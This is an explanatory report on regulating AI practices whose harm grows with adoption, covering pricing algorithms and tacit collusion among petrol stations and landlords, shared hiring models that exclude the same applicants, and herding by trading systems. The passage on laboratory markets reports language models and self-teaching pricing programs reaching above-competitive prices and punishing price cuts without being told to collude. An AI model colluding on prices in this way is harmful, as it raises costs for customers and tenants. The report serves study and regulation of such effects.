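# Regulating AI practices that do harm only when widely adopted

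## How a practice can be harmless when rare and harmful when common

Firms now leave many routine decisions to software, such as what rent to ask for an apartment, which job applicants to interview and when to sell a share. Often a few suppliers serve a whole market. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) describes a growing trade in pricing algorithms that one company licenses to competing sellers of apartments, petrol and hotel rooms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the products of one vendor, HireVue. Such software may do nothing objectionable at any single firm. Any harm depends on how many other firms in the same market run the same program or one that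 behaves much like it.

Harm is adoption-dependent when the harm per user rises with the share of a market that uses the same or similar AI. That share is the adoption rate, which some papers call "penetration". It depends on how the market is defined. For example, an AI used by forty percent of a city's landlords might cover a very different share of its apartments or of the leases signed this year. A market reaches saturation when nearly every firm that could use the practice does.

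Most harm from products, by contrast, grows in proportion to use. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A million conversations produce ten cases of dangerous advice and ten million produce a hundred, but the risk in each conversation stays the same. The total harm can be enormous and may deserve strict rules, but a regulator can work it out by testing the chatbot on its own to find the error rate, then multiplying by the number of conversations.

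Testing one system in isolation misses harm that depends on wide adoption. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the aggregate results of wide deployment "diffusion effects" and argue that nobody can predict them by examining a single model. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, draws the legal consequence that a system regulators class as low-risk can become high-risk because firms deploy it differently, even if the technology doesn't change. Both papers make conceptual arguments and don't measure an actual case.

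### Three shapes of total harm

Suppose a market has 100 equal firms, and a practice does $100 million of harm a year once all of them have adopted it. The harm could build up in different ways as adoption spreads. It may be proportional, with each adopter adding $1 million. It may accelerate, with each new adopter adding more than the last, as happens if the total harm in millions of dollars is n²/100, where n is the number of adopters. Or it may stay at zero until adoption passes a threshold, here 60 firms, after which each further adopter adds $2.5 million.

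| Adopters | Proportional harm ($ million) | Accelerating harm ($ million) | Threshold harm ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 64 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The accelerating and threshold columns are adoption-dependent, so early data are a poor guide to the harm at wider adoption. With ten adopters and perfect measurement, a regulator would find $1 million of harm under the accelerating curve. Scaling that up in proportion predicts $10 million at saturation, a tenth of the true figure. Under the threshold curve, the regulator would find no harm until the 61st firm adopts.

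*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a threshold in AI use. In the model, people hand work to AI because it saves effort. Output quality may even improve while few people do this, but past a critical level of adoption it deteriorates, because errors spread while people lose the ability to catch them. Each person still has reason to delegate, so adoption continues even as the collective result gets worse. The model shows how a threshold could arise but does not estimate where it lies.

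### Why every firm adopts anyway

The accelerating curve alone shows why markets do not stop at a sensible level by themselves. Suppose each of the 100 firms gains $0.3 million a year by adopting, and n adopters cause total harm of n²/100 million dollars. The nth adopter then adds n²/100 − (n−1)²/100 = (2n−1)/100 million dollars of harm. The 11th adopter adds $0.21 million, less than the $0.3 million it gains. The 81st gains the same amount and adds $1.61 million of harm, though it runs the same software in the same way.

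Each additional adoption produces a net gain for firms and everyone else combined as long as it adds less harm than the $0.3 million the adopting firm gains. The 15th adopter adds $0.29 million of harm and the 16th adds $0.31 million, so the best number of adopters is 15. Together they gain $4.5 million and cause $2.25 million of harm, for a net gain of $2.25 million. At 30 adopters, total gains equal total harm. If all 100 firms adopt, they gain $30 million and cause $100 million of harm, for a net loss of $70 million.

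If nothing prevents them, all 100 firms adopt the practice. When the harm falls on customers or job applicants, each firm gains $0.3 million and bears none of the harm. All 100 adopt even when the harm falls on the adopting firms themselves. If that harm is spread evenly over the 100 firms, the 81st adopter bears one hundredth of the $1.61 million it adds, about $16,000, and gains $300,000. Every other firm also gains more by adopting than its share of the harm it adds, so they all adopt, and each ends up $0.7 million worse off than if none had.

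In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) worked out the general theory of such choices. He began with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the other players did, although one of them called it foolish. Schelling studied either-or decisions in which each person's payoff depends only on how many others choose the same way. He showed that when everyone makes their best individual choice, the result can be one that everyone would prefer to avoid.

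Schelling's result on voluntary restraint also applies to the 100 firms. Suppose the firms share the harm evenly, and 17 of them agree to refuse the software while the other 83 adopt it. Each of the 17 then loses $0.69 million, slightly less than the $0.70 million it would lose if all 100 adopted. But a firm that quits the pact cuts its loss to about $0.41 million, so the pact needs enforcement. If customers bear the harm instead, the firms have no reason to form a pact.

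The other result is that the best outcome can be for only some to participate. Schelling's example is smallpox vaccination, where it may be best to vaccinate fewer than everybody, and somebody must then decide who goes without. Here the ideal is 15 adopters, and somebody would have to decide which 15 firms receive the $0.3 million. A complete ban avoids that decision but gives up the $2.25 million.

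### Where the dependence comes from

A practice can become harmful as it spreads by weakening price competition. A seller who raises prices alone loses customers to rivals, and the fear of losing them keeps prices down. The seller loses fewer customers if rivals raise their prices too. Software can make prices rise together when each firm's program reacts to the others' prices, or when rivals license a common pricing algorithm (software that one supplier provides to two or more competitors). Prices may then stay above the competitive level because the firms adapt to each other, without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports a proof that even seemingly benign algorithms, each pursuing its own firm's profit, can produce high prices.

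Theoretical models differ on what happens as more rivals adopt the same pricing algorithm. Harrington (2020) found an anticompetitive effect with a single adopter and a larger one with more adopters. In the later model by Harrington and Ortner, where the supplier designs the software to maximise its own licensing profit, the average price does not rise. Wider adoption instead makes prices vary more with demand, so they are higher when demand is strong and lower when it is weak.

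In hiring, the harm comes from employers making the same errors. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and a group of people apply to all ten. If the employers judge independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. Now suppose some of them buy the same screening model, so that they always reject the same people. If five employers share the model, all ten reject 0.4% of applicants. With eight sharing it, the figure is 6.4%, and with all ten it is 40%, even though each employer is no stricter than before. Each additional user of the model multiplies the number of people rejected everywhere by two and a half, so here too the harm accelerates as adoption spreads.

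This condition, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors, is called algorithmic monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so buying from different vendors may protect applicants less than it appears to. Real decisions fall between full independence and perfect agreement. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among applicants screened by one vendor, more were rejected everywhere than chance would predict. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of such exclusion.

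Trading systems can do damage by crowding into the same trades. One fund that sells a share by mistake barely moves its price, and another fund's opposite mistake may cancel it. But if a thousand funds use systems that read the same news the same way, they all sell at once, and the price falls well below what the share is worth. Adding more traders helps cancel out independent mistakes, but not the ones they have in common.

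Wider adoption of AI trading can also do good. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated markets, a growing share of AI traders brought prices closer to true value when the information they shared was sound, and drove prices away from it when that information was wrong. A regulator can therefore use the adoption rate to estimate how far a shared mistake would spread, but cannot judge from that rate alone whether a market is in danger.

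### Proof of effects and rules about conduct

Law has two broad ways of dealing with business conduct that may do harm. An effects-based standard condemns conduct only on proof of actual or likely harmful effects. A conduct rule forbids or requires specified conduct without proof of harm in the particular case. Competition law contains both, as the OECD's *Safe Harbours and Legal Presumptions in Competition Law* (2017) explains. It prohibits naked price fixing, a bare agreement among rivals on what to charge, regardless of its effects. Where the effects of conduct are ambiguous, it may prohibit the conduct only if someone shows that it harms competition. A hockey league that makes helmets compulsory has adopted a conduct rule, because the referee need not show that a bareheaded player was likely to get hurt.

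Effects-based standards are attractive because they leave harmless conduct alone. With ten adopters in the 100-firm market, the practice does $1 million of harm and brings $3 million of gains, so a court that weighs the two has no reason to condemn it. When all 100 firms adopt it, the practice is plainly harmful, but the case against any one firm is still weak, because each can truthfully say that without it total harm would fall only from $100 million to about $98 million.

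Proving harm also takes time. The European Union gave this as a reason for its Digital Markets Act, which sets duties in advance for the largest online platforms. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), competition enforcement happens after the event and requires an extensive investigation of often very complex facts, case by case. The detection lag is the time between the start of harm and the arrival of evidence good enough to act on, and adoption can increase a lot during it.

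A preemptive rule is a conduct rule that lawmakers or regulators adopt before anyone has measured the harm it targets. It avoids the detection lag but risks forbidding something useful. Suppose the harm in the 100-firm market were a tenth of what the example assumed. Full adoption would then bring $30 million of gains against $10 million of harm, and a ban would forgo a net $20 million a year. With ten adopters, the original and smaller harm estimates differ by only $0.9 million across the whole market, which ordinary fluctuations in prices or hiring could easily hide.

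### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described this predicament in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change early on, when too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

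Adoption-dependent harm worsens the first half of the dilemma, which is the difficulty of detecting harm early. With most technologies, early harm exists but investigators have not yet noticed it or traced its cause. Here, much of the harm has not yet happened, so investigators cannot find it in the data however carefully they look. The second half, the difficulty of changing an established practice, still applies fully, because by the time adoption is saturated, 100 firms have built their operations around the software and will defend it.

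*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real and widespread but that regulators have often coped with it. They did well when a new technology did harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. They had much more difficulty when the risk depended on how people and institutions responded to the technology, or when the technology was diffuse and loosely defined.

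Regulators can anticipate some of the harm from these AI practices because economists have long understood price coordination and herd selling. But the size of the harm depends on how rivals, employers and traders react to one another, which makes it hard to predict for most of these practices. Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is a reason to think about timing before most firms have adopted a practice.

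A regulator first has to establish that the harm depends on adoption, then check whether laws that require proof of harmful effects already cover the harm, and then decide whether to act before anyone can measure it. If it decides to act, it must choose what the rule forbids and set the rule's adoption trigger, the adoption rate or user count at which legal duties begin.

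## Measuring whether pricing software raises prices as more rivals adopt it

To find out whether a price rise depends on how many sellers use the software, an investigator has to compare markets where few sellers use it with similar markets where many do. Comparing users with non-users inside one market can mislead. If the software pushes up its users' prices, their rivals can charge more too, and the gap between the two groups then understates the harm. A gap may also appear without any loss of competition, because the software may match prices to demand better than a manager does.

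The investigator also needs to know which firms use the software, and firms rarely disclose this. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) names this as a key reason evidence linking such software to higher prices was missing for so long. Two teams of economists have found ways round the problem, one studying German petrol stations and the other American apartments.

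### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change immediately to a federal transparency unit, which shares the new prices with the apps and websites that drivers use. Pricing software that learns from market data became widely available to stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what then happened to stations' margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale prices of fuel.

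The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in a short article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked how often each station changed its prices in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they searched for the week of the most abrupt change, known as a structural break. A single break might come from a new manager or a new competitor nearby, so they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its measures had breaks within four weeks. About 20% of stations met that condition, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017.

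Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. An ambitious manager, for instance, might buy the software and negotiate harder with suppliers in the same month. To address this, the team used decisions by brand headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that makes a firm more likely to adopt but does not otherwise affect its prices. A brand can subsidise software and train staff, which makes its stations more likely to adopt regardless of local circumstances. Headquarters do not announce these decisions, so the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. The estimate would be biased if a brand changed its pricing policy in some other way when it took up the software.

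By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on how many competitors a station had and how many of them adopted. In the draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change in margins. If the software had worked only by forecasting demand better, it should have helped them too. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, compared with markets where neither had. The journal version adds markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

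The estimated effect has changed as the method changed. The 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors estimated that margins rise 28% where both stations adopt. The 2021 draft, which tracked three pricing habits and classed about 30% of stations as adopters, estimated 38%. According to Clark and Ershov, the version accepted by the journal gives "almost 40 percent" for small markets where every station adopts. All versions find that partial adoption in these markets has no effect on margins.

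The 2021 draft also examines how margins rose. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station that undercuts its rival gains customers only until the rival responds, so an instant response removes the reason to undercut. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Simulated pricing programs can also take a long time to settle on a strategy, and the authors conclude that the stations' software gradually learned tacit collusion.

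#### A local threshold and a national curve

In a market with two stations, the adoption rate can only be zero, 50% or 100%, and the harm appears only at 100%. This threshold applies separately in each small market, and the national pattern looks different. Suppose each station adopts independently of its rival, and margins rise by 38% only where both have adopted.

| Stations using the software | Two-station markets where both use it | Average rise in margins across all two-station markets |
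|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 24% |
| 100% | 100% | 38% |

Nationally, the harm accelerates smoothly as adoption rises, with no visible threshold. At 20% adoption, a regulator looking at the national average would see almost nothing, although drivers in one in 25 two-station markets would already face the full 38%. Regulators therefore have to measure adoption among petrol stations by town or postcode, because that is where stations compete.

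Because margins did not rise immediately, an investigator who checked six months after adoption would have wrongly cleared the software, even in markets where every station used it. If most stations adopted it in mid-2017, the harm began around mid-2018. The first working paper appeared in 2020 and the journal article in 2024, so detection took roughly two to six years, even though the government was already collecting every price.

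The German data also don't show which supplier's software each station used. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, partly to learn whether margins rise because rivals use the same program or because they use pricing software at all. If different programs can also raise margins, a rule aimed only at pricing algorithms that rivals share would miss part of the harm.

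### American apartments

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media to find out when each property management company began using pricing software, and which supplier's. They matched this to annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas, about 37,000 buildings by the end of the period. By 2019, 25% of the buildings, containing 34% of the apartments, used such software. The two dominant products were RealPage's YieldStar and its rival Lease Rent Options (LRO), which had similar market shares until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. The two systems continued to run separately through 2019.

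During the 2009 recession, landlords who used the software charged about 4% less than non-adopters with comparable buildings in the same city. By 2015 they charged nearly 3% more and left more apartments empty. Calder-Wang and Kim attribute the recession discount to faster reactions. Landlords without the software were slow to notice that demand had fallen and kept asking for last year's rent, while adopters cut rents and filled their buildings. Researchers who looked only at 2009 would have concluded that the software lowers rents. With only 2015 data, they could not have told whether adopters charged more because they reacted faster or because competition had weakened, since either would lead adopters to charge more in a boom.

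To distinguish between the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at how adopters' rents and occupancy change as more landlords in the neighbourhood use the same software. If the software only helps landlords react faster, wider adoption should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, up in a boom and down in a slump. If it raises rents as a cartel would, rents should go up and occupancy down, because some tenants won't rent at the higher price.

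Calder-Wang and Kim found the second pattern. Within census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, an increase of 50 percentage points in the share of apartments using YieldStar was associated with rents about 2% higher in YieldStar buildings and occupancy about 2 points lower. For LRO the figures were about 3.6% and 2.8 points. The rival product's share had no significant effect on rents or occupancy. When they used postcodes instead of tracts, the results for LRO held up but those for YieldStar were no longer statistically significant, so the finding depends partly on how small an area the investigator treats as a market.

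Another possible explanation is that buildings in high-adoption neighbourhoods became more expensive to run, in which case their owners would have raised rents and lost some tenants anyway. The regressions also cannot show whether there is a threshold at which to set an adoption trigger, because they fit a straight line, which assumes that going from 10% to 20% adoption has the same effect as going from 70% to 80%.

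#### Testing for joint profit maximisation

Calder-Wang and Kim dealt with the cost problem by modelling how tenants choose apartments in ten cities. The model estimates how many tenants a building loses when it raises its rent, and where they go. From this the economists could calculate the markup over cost that a landlord would choose if each owner maximised the profit of its own buildings, and the markup if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit, as if they belonged to one company.

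Subtracting each calculated markup from the actual rent leaves an implied cost. If the assumption behind the markup is right, this cost should not vary with things that affect only markups, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby. For 2009 to 2017, the assumption that users of the same software maximised their joint profit passed this check better than the assumption that each maximised its own, for both YieldStar and LRO. The test could not establish whether YieldStar users also coordinated with LRO users.

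The test compares two descriptions of rents and does not observe anyone coordinating. It also assumes that Calder-Wang and Kim modelled tenants' choices well enough, although their method tolerates some error in that model. They conclude that rents look as if users of the same software were maximising their joint profits. They do not know how the software produced that result and do not judge whether it was legal.

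#### Why the estimates range from $25 to $70 a month

In 2019, the markup under joint profit maximisation exceeded the competitive markup by an average of $24.90 per apartment per month, about 1.4% of the average rent of $1,798. The effect is small because large apartment buildings compete with a lot of other housing. In the model, 79% of households that leave one of these buildings move to a rental outside the dataset, and the software's users cannot capture those households by coordinating.

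RealPage's disclosed user numbers imply about 4.2 million apartments nationwide. Applying the $24.90 to all of them gives $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. Calder-Wang and Kim report $1.5 billion a year, which does not match their monthly figure. They assume that the ten cities are typical. They regard their estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out any increase by landlords who do not use the software but can charge more when their rivals do.

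Six days after the date on the paper, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) presented slides under the same main title at a Federal Trade Commission conference, giving the figure as $53. The paper also includes that number, as the markup that would result if RealPage, having bought LRO, coordinated all its customers as a single group. The merger made this possible, but the evidence for 2018 and 2019 does not support full coordination. The test favoured partial coordination over competition, but could not distinguish full coordination from competition. The $25 figure describes the market as it probably was in 2019.

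In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of $70 a month, based on its own nationwide calculation for 2023. Rents had risen a lot since 2019, and a markup that stays at the same percentage of rent grows in dollars as rent rises. The gap between $25 and $70 therefore doesn't mean that coordination had become almost three times as effective.

The jump from $25 to $53 is the most useful of these results for studying adoption, because the same apartments use software in both calculations and only the size of the coordinating group differs. Merging two groups of similar size roughly doubles the harm per apartment. If that relation held generally, total harm would rise with the square of the group's size, as in the accelerating curve for the 100 firms. A regulator would then need to measure each supplier's adoption rate separately, and again when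 suppliers merge, because two suppliers with 30% of a city each would do much less harm than one with 60%.

### A test based on the adoption rate

Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, uses the adoption rate to test whether firms adopted a supplier's software independently or as part of a common plan. The test starts from the supplier's incentives. The most a supplier can charge a firm is the difference between the firm's profit with the program and without it.

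Suppose each landlord decides independently whether to buy the pricing program. If the supplier designs it to set high rents, each user gains because rivals who also use it charge more. But a landlord who doesn't buy it gains even more by undercutting the users. Setting high average rents therefore makes landlords less willing to pay for the program. The supplier does best by keeping the average rent at the competitive level and charging for the program's ability to follow demand more closely than landlords could themselves. The average rent then stays the same however many landlords adopt the program.

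If a group of firms agrees that either all of them adopt or none do, no member can stay out and profit from the others' high prices. The supplier therefore designs the program to maximise the group's joint profit. As the group grows, fewer outsiders remain to undercut it, so the average price rises with the adoption rate.

A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose each firm's sales equal 100, minus its own price, plus half its rivals' average price. The 100 is an average, and the actual figure varies with demand. Each unit costs $50 to supply, and the competitive price without any software is $100. Harrington's formulas then give these average prices.

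| Adoption rate | Adopters, independent adoption | Adopters, coordinated adoption | Non-adopters, coordinated adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100 | $103 | $100 |
| 50% | $100 | $109 | $101 |
| 80% | $100 | $117 | $104 |
| 100% | $100 | $125 | none left |

Under coordination, going from no adoption to 50% raises adopters' prices by about $8.50, and going from 50% to 100% raises them by another $16.50. The harm accelerates as adoption grows, but any adoption does some harm. If firms adopt the software independently, average prices never rise, so a regulator concerned only with average prices would not need an adoption trigger.

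An investigator first obtains the list of adopters, their adoption dates and their prices, by legal order if necessary. The investigator then compares cities or periods with different adoption rates to estimate whether adopters charge more when adoption is higher, after allowing for costs and other influences on price. Non-adopters' prices should also rise under coordination, but Harrington considers them less reliable because non-adopters may take time to adjust. In the example, these prices would also be hard to use because they have risen by only about $1 at 50% adoption.

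The model assumes many small, similar firms with the same costs, one supplier of the pricing program, and demand that changes linearly with price. It also assumes that firms without the program cannot follow changes in demand, and that the supplier adjusts the program as adoption spreads. Harrington expects the main result to hold when firms differ or demand is less regular, although the average price under independent adoption may then not exactly equal the competitive level.

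The test can fail on real data in several ways. If high-cost firms adopt first, adopters' average price may fall as lower-cost firms join, which hides coordination. If firms without the software also belong to the agreement, every firm charges the monopoly price whatever the adoption rate. The choice of period matters too, because prices swing more with demand as independent adoption spreads. In the example, when demand is 20 units above its average, independent adopters charge $111 at 20% adoption and $117 at 80%. An investigator with data only from a boom would see prices rising with adoption and could wrongly infer an agreement. The data should also cover a slump, as Calder-Wang and Kim's do.

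A positive result is also weaker evidence of an agreement than Harrington's model suggests. Harrington cites the German study as a proof of concept because prices there were higher when more stations adopted the software. But the study suggests that the software learned to avoid price cuts without any agreement, and Harrington's model doesn't include programs that learn in this way. A court that needs proof of an agreement would have to rule out that explanation, but a regulator who only needs to know whether the harm depends on adoption can use the result either way.

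### When one adopter is enough

In some models, prices rise as soon as a single firm adopts pricing software. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, models firms that use simple rules to respond to rivals' prices, where some firms can respond faster than others. Prices can then exceed the competitive level without collusion.

Harrington's example with two firms shows how one firm's pricing software can raise both firms' prices. When both firms set prices by hand at the same time, each charges $100. Then one buys software that instantly picks its most profitable response to whatever the other charges. The slower firm knows that if it raises its price, the software will raise the rival's price too, so it will lose fewer customers than before. Its most profitable price is now about $103.60, which it charges without having bought software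 or agreed to anything, and the software responds with $100.90. Both firms earn more, the adopter gains the most, and customers pay more whichever firm they buy from.

If this effect is common, harm begins with the first adopter, and a rule that applies only from 30% or 50% adoption would miss the harm below that level. But the German study found no change in margins when one of two stations adopted. In the example, a single adopter raises margins by about 4.5% on average, which could be hard to detect and is far less than the 38% the German study found under full adoption. The effect may also depend on the kind of software. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that RealPage's product does not set rents by a fixed rule based on competitors' rents, so they do not think models that assume such a rule fit the apartment market.

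A regulator could treat the two kinds of harm separately. When one firm's pricing software reacts quickly to rivals, the harm depends on how the software responds, which the regulator can examine at that firm. A rule that takes effect once adoption reaches a set level makes sense for the additional harm that appears when rivals use similar software.

### Laboratory markets

In simulations and experiments, researchers can choose which firms get an algorithm. Assad and colleagues review simulations by Timo Klein and by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which self-teaching programs compete repeatedly, settle on prices above the competitive level, and punish any program that cuts its price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in competition with one another. The models quickly reached prices above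 the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

These experiments show what can happen when every seller in the market uses an algorithm. They provide little evidence about what happens at 30% or 60% adoption. They also leave out the managers who decide whether to use the software and whether to follow its advice.

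The result can reverse when people choose whether to use the software's prices. Hans-Theo Normann and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which participants could let a program that had learned to collude set their prices, or receive its recommendations and override them. Prices were no higher than in markets where people set every price themselves. A participant who expects the others to follow a high-price program has a reason to undercut them, much like the landlord in Harrington's model who doesn't adopt the software.

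How a regulator counts adoption matters because a firm that pays for software but ignores its recommendations adds little to the harm. Apartment managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of RealPage's recommendations, so having the software in that market is nearly the same as following it. If 60% of a city's apartments had the software and managers accepted 85% of its recommendations, it would set about 51% of rents. If they accepted only 30%, it would set 18%, and a trigger based on the number of licences would greatly overstate the risk.

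### Pooled information instead of collusion

Rents might also rise because landlords who pool their data learn more about tenants. RealPage says its software uses aggregated, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. A landlord who used to set low rents to keep the building full might learn from these estimates that tenants would pay more. The landlord would then raise the rent, whatever nearby landlords did.

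This would explain higher rents, but it does not easily explain lower occupancy. In Calder-Wang and Kim's analysis, as adoption spreads, correcting mistakes of this kind should make adopters' rents and occupancy move in the same direction. In the data, rents rose and occupancy fell.

Pooled data could still produce that pattern if the software uses them to estimate tenants' sensitivity to price incorrectly. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it raises its rent by 1% on its own, but that the large buildings lose only about 1.3% if they all raise rents by 1% together. When software raises rents in many buildings at once, few tenants leave, because the neighbouring buildings have become more expensive too. If the software sets rents based on that result, it underestimates how many tenants a single landlord would lose by raising the rent alone,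 and recommends further increases. Calder-Wang and Kim list errors of this sort among the possible causes of the high rents.

Whether an adoption threshold makes sense depends on how the software uses pooled data. If it only shows landlords what tenants will pay, each landlord may raise the rent for reasons that have little to do with how many others use the software, and a threshold would serve no clear purpose. If it wrongly treats joint rent increases as evidence that tenants don't mind paying, the error grows with every building that joins, so the harm depends on adoption even though nobody has colluded. Rents and occupancy alone cannot show whether the software is using tenants' response to price in one building or across all its users' buildings, but an authority with the power to demand the program and its data could check directly.

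## Measuring the harm when many organisations use the same model

Investigators can measure the effects of rental pricing software by comparing rents and vacancies between neighbourhoods. A shared hiring model is harder to assess this way because each employer can reject as many people as before, so its effects may not be visible at any single employer.

The earlier example of ten employers included deserved rejections. Suppose now that each employer wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and every qualified person applies to all ten. If five employers share a model, they again make one decision between them. That leaves six separate decisions, so the chance that all ten employers wrongly reject a given qualified person is 0.2^6.

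| Employers sharing one model | Independent decisions | Chance that all ten wrongly reject a person | People affected per 100,000 qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.00001% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.0064% | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.8% | 800 |
| 9 | 2 | 4% | 4,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 20% | 20,000 |

Every row has the same total of 200,000 wrongful rejections. When the employers err independently, 89% of applicants are wrongly rejected at least once and almost nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. When all ten share the model, 20% of applicants are wrongly rejected by every employer and the other 80% by none. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this "outcome homogenisation", meaning that the same person gets the same result from one decision-maker after another.

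The largest supplier's adoption rate is a poor guide to this harm. If five employers use one vendor's model and the other five use another's, an applicant to all ten faces only two independent decisions. With a 20% chance of rejection in each, the chance that all ten employers reject the applicant is 4%. It is also 4% when nine employers share a model and the tenth decides alone. When five share a model and the other five each decide alone, the chance is 625 times smaller than when two vendors supply five employers each, although the largest supplier's adoption rate is 50% in both cases.

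Even the 4% figure assumes that the two vendors' models err independently. Their error correlation is zero when their errors are unrelated and one when they err on exactly the same people. If each model wrongly rejects 20% of people, the chance that both wrongly reject the same person is 4% plus 16% times the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 12%, three times the figure for independent models.

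### Better for each firm, worse for all

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms sharing a hiring program can make worse hires overall, even when the program is more accurate than any firm's own judgement. A regulator therefore cannot assume that shared models improve hiring overall, which might have been a reason to tolerate some wrongful exclusion.

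In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm either ranks the candidates privately or uses the program, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firm then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. A private ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the program does so 60% of the time. In one of the ranking models the paper uses, the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. It gives these average values for a firm's hire:

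| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | $124,150 | $122,880 |
| Firm uses the program | $127,660 | $123,580 |

Each firm gains by using the program, whatever its rival does, so both use it and each ends up about $570 worse off than if neither had. They lose because a shared ranking assesses the best candidate only once. If the program ranks that person last, neither firm hires them, which happens 12.7% of the time. With private rankings, the firm that hires second makes its own assessment of the remaining candidates, and the best candidate goes unhired only 11.6% of the time.

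The proof requires two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first person on either list must be better on average than the second, which makes a separate ranking worth having. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately, because a less accurate rival leaves better people to hire. If both conditions hold, then for any level of private accuracy, some more accurate program produces the paradox.

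The Mallows model always meets these conditions, but other standard models don't always. If each firm sees a candidate's true value plus random noise, the conditions hold for three candidates under two common kinds of noise, but under one of these they can fail with 15 candidates. In the well-known Plackett–Luce model, it makes no difference whether equally accurate rankings are shared or independent.

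The loss also tends to be small. In the example above, the paradox occurs only if the program puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a less accurate program, at least one firm would do better to rank privately, and with a more accurate one, sharing improves the hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4%, and another, with three firms, where each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem still means that a regulator cannot infer from better hiring at one firm that the whole market hires better.

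### Rejections by one vendor's models

The hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues is the first to follow real applicants across many employers that use the same vendor. The vendor, pymetrics, asked applicants to play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, it trained a model on the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff, and the model either recommended an applicant or did not. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million people made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which the researchers treat as rejections because employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

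Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. To estimate how much of this was chance, the researchers calculated how often all the applications would be rejected if each position had a different, randomly chosen applicant. The actual rate was higher for every number of applications. If ten independent decisions each rejected 41.8% of people, only about 0.02% would be rejected by all ten. This is a rough comparison, because the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate.

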